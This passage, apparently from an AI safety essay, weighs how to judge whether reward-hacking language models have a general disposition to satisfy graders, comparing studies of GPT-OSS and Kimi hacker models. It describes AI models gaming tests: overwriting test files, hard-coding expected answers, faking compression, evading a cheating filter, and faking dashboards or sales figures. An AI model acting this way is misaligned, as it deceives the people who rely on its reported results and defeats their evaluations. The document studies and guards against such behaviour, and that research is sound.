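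The last column allows for overlap between findings. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, for any given agent, the findings are independent. If the false success in the unfamiliar field and the substitution after the repair were both faked dashboards, the third finding partly repeats the second. Giving it half weight means using the square roots of its likelihoods, which are about 0.32, 0.22, 0.55 and 0.77. The probability of appearance-seeking then falls from 0.71 to 0.59. If the third finding only repeated the others, it should get no weight, and the probability would stay at 0.42. Half weight is only a rule of thumb. It would be better to estimate how likely each agent was to produce the third finding given that it had produced the other two.

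The result also depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.03 for appearance-seeking and the other priors scaled up to match, the same three findings at full weight give it a probability of about 0.41. With a prior of 0.30, they give about 0.9. People who agree on every experiment can therefore still disagree about the agent because their priors differ, and they should say so instead of arguing about the experiments. If the prediction had failed and the agent had not turned to a new false sign after the repair, the probability of appearance-seeking would have dropped from 0.42 to about 0.26.

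The calculation treats the four agents as exclusive, but most real models are mixtures of them. For a mixture, 0.71 is better read as the probability that appearance-seeking explains this set of findings than that it explains everything the model does.

### Are the two pairs of reward hackers the same?

Two studies of models that had learned to hack reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that their GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 cheated very unevenly across tasks, and concluded that the models had learned a toolkit of exploits with no general disposition behind it. Højmark and colleagues changed what two of Redwood Research's hacking models, also a GPT-OSS 120B and a Kimi K2.5, believed about their graders, and concluded that training to hack had given the models "a broad tendency to satisfy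 the grader".

The two studies very probably describe the same models, or at least models from the same project. Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, mentored Yudelson and Ivanov. They also used test tasks by Aghyad Deeb, who answered questions about Redwood's models for the other team. Both studies also report that GPT-OSS took to hacking more readily than Kimi and was more open about it. Yudelson and Ivanov report that GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "but we can cheat" before cheating, and that they never saw Kimi announce that it would cheat.

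However, neither team says that its models are the ones the other studied. Højmark and colleagues refer only to a forthcoming Redwood paper. They describe both hackers as changing the files that contain the tests, but Yudelson and Ivanov list many other exploits. In the tasks Yudelson and Ivanov wrote themselves, Kimi most often wrote the expected answers into its code. They also released several intermediate versions, so the teams may have tested different stages of the same training.

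### What each study measured

If the models are the same, the two conclusions conflict less than they appear to. To cheat on an unfamiliar task, a model has to work out what the grader measures, find a weakness and exploit it. In the belief-change experiment, the model had already learned from documents what the grader liked, and using a different kind of quotation mark had no drawback. A model that readily pleases graders but seldom investigates them would do badly in the maze and still follow the grader's preference in Python.

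Højmark and colleagues say that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A model might always skip difficult tests out of habit, without considering reward, and a model that does consider reward might still behave well.

A toolkit alone is no longer enough to explain GPT-OSS's behavior. When the documents described the grader and users as having opposing preferences about lists, the model's use of comprehensions differed by 29 percentage points before it learned to hack and by 83 afterwards. Learning to overwrite tests wouldn't obviously cause that increase. Results for the three style choices also matched closely, although each comparison between them used only three pairs of parties. The models still hacked after learning the implanted beliefs. On a task with an impossible test, that test passed in 39% of the GPT-OSS hacker's runs, compared with 16% for the original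 model after the same treatment.

But "broad" here means broader than the exploits the models had learned, not broader than programming, since every task in the experiment involved writing Python. Together with the lower rate of hacking outside software tasks, this suggests that GPT-OSS learned to satisfy graders when it is writing code and has the grading criteria, and that it has only a weak tendency to look for those criteria.

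The toolkit fits Kimi better, because Kimi's difference between the grader and users rose only from 0 to 7 points. But the figures may be low partly because Kimi seldom considered the implanted beliefs. On the promise-breaking task, the original Kimi mentioned the implanted preference about lists in roughly 12% of its reasoning, and the hacker in only about 1%.

Some exploits from training fall between a fixed trick and an adaptive tendency. When a task called for a compression algorithm, a model could save the uncompressed data in a separate file and return a short string, which looked like excellent compression. Kimi once wrote "import" and "lib" as separate pieces to get past a filter against cheating. These exploits closely suited their tasks, but training rewarded them, so they are weak evidence of what either model would invent without that reward. On some tasks, GPT-OSS tried to solve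 the problem honestly and cheated only after failing, which fits the "light drive" that Yudelson and Ivanov describe.

Khursheed and colleagues partly replicated this work by training GPT-OSS 20B on some of the same coding tasks. Its rate of hacking rose from 3% to 38% on programming puzzles whose tests contradict the instructions, but only slightly on larger software projects with the same flaw and on the short tasks in School of Reward Hacks, which mostly involve writing text. They gave the same training to copies that had already learned a rule against gaming evaluations. These copies still learned to hack the coding tasks, but they hacked less than GPT-OSS 20B on School of Reward Hacks. A model can therefore break a rule on one kind of task and largely follow it on another.

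In Yudelson and Ivanov's study, telling a model during training never to hack had little lasting effect on its behaviour. But *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, by the belief-change team, predicts that such prompts would make reward-seeking rise much faster during training. Applying the belief-change method to these prompted models would test that prediction and could show how much the two measures differ. If the gap in the grader's favour had grown a lot while hacking had barely changed, the two methods would clearly be measuring different things.

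Repeating the belief-change experiment outside programming would also help. The documents could claim that graders like business letters to open with a first name and that users prefer a surname. If learning to hack widened the gap for Python but left it unchanged for letters, the tendency would be confined to code.

### Verdicts with a stated range

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the words "general" and "broad", which don't specify a range of tasks. A useful verdict specifies the range it applies to and goes no further than the evidence.

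| Verdict | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A local fault | The model misreports its work on one kind of task | Repeated runs, and a grading error or gap in knowledge that explains them |
| A habit | One misleading response recurs on several kinds of task | The response also appears where it makes the work look worse |
| A set of tricks | The model has several exploits and no tendency behind them | The model notices openings that fit none of its exploits and leaves them alone |
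| A bounded disposition | Within a stated range, the model produces whatever its judge will accept as success | Its false signs of success change with a randomly assigned judge, including an unfamiliar kind, as someone predicted in advance |
| A general disposition | The model does this on most kinds of work | The same results in several fields unlike its training and unlike each other |

The verdict's range should specify the model version, the software around it, the kind and length of task, and who judges the work. A verdict might read, "On unattended repair jobs that last more than an hour, this version of the agent fakes whatever it expects the manager to look at." A reader can test that claim and see that it doesn't cover short jobs or translation. More evidence from inside the range makes the verdict more certain but doesn't widen it, so a thousand more of these repair jobs wouldn't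 show that the disposition is general.

A verdict also has to say what the model seeks. Redwood Research complains in *Fitness-Seekers* that people don't carefully enough distinguish reward-seeking from similar motivations that are at least as plausible and carry different risks. By this standard, the GPT-OSS hacker has a bounded disposition to follow what it believes graders reward, at least on short Python problems. The evidence on Kimi supports at most "a set of tricks", and only provisionally, because when Kimi didn't use an opening, it often hadn't found one. Neither study shows appearance-seeking, because neither measured whether the models tried to make their work look successful.

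### The costs of being wrong

A developer that attributes a disposition too readily may retrain the model at great expense and leave in place the faulty test that taught the behaviour. It may also restrict a useful model needlessly.

The retraining could also do harm. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only teach a model what graders reward in those particular situations. Their earlier work found preliminary evidence that alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. If the original problem was only a habit, penalising it in obvious tests might teach the model to pay attention to being tested.

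The harms of attributing a disposition too slowly are harder to see. Evaluations lose much of their value, because a model that only seeks its grader's approval can still score well. The usual remedy for a faulty proxy is to train on more varied tasks, but a model that correctly guesses what each new grader will reward will pass those too. Meanwhile, people act on the model's work. In the retailer's case, they might order stock based on invented sales figures.

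Even a correct attribution doesn't mean the model is a determined enemy. Redwood Research considers fitness-seekers notably safer in many ways than schemers, whose aims require control of the whole world's resources. Separate instances of a fitness-seeker generally don't share a goal, and many could be satisfied with modest or even trivial resources. But they still carry some risk of the same catastrophic outcomes.

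A developer doesn't need the same confidence for every response. Suppose a precaution costs c and prevents a loss L if the agent is appearance-seeking, but achieves nothing otherwise. If p is the probability of appearance-seeking, the precaution is worthwhile when

- p × L > c, or p > c/L

Suppose, again with invented figures, that undetected fakery would cost the retailer $1 million a year. Random checks by staff cost $150,000, so they are worthwhile once p exceeds 0.15. The first finding in the Bayesian example was enough to justify them, since it raised p from 0.10 to 0.18. Retraining costs $650,000, so it is worthwhile only once p exceeds 0.65. That holds at 0.71 but not at 0.59, so the decision depends on whether the retailer counts the overlapping finding in full.

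Random checks would also catch mistakes, copied habits and tricks, so they are worthwhile at an even lower probability. The retailer can start them while its verdict is still "a local fault", without exaggerating what it knows about the agent to justify being careful.
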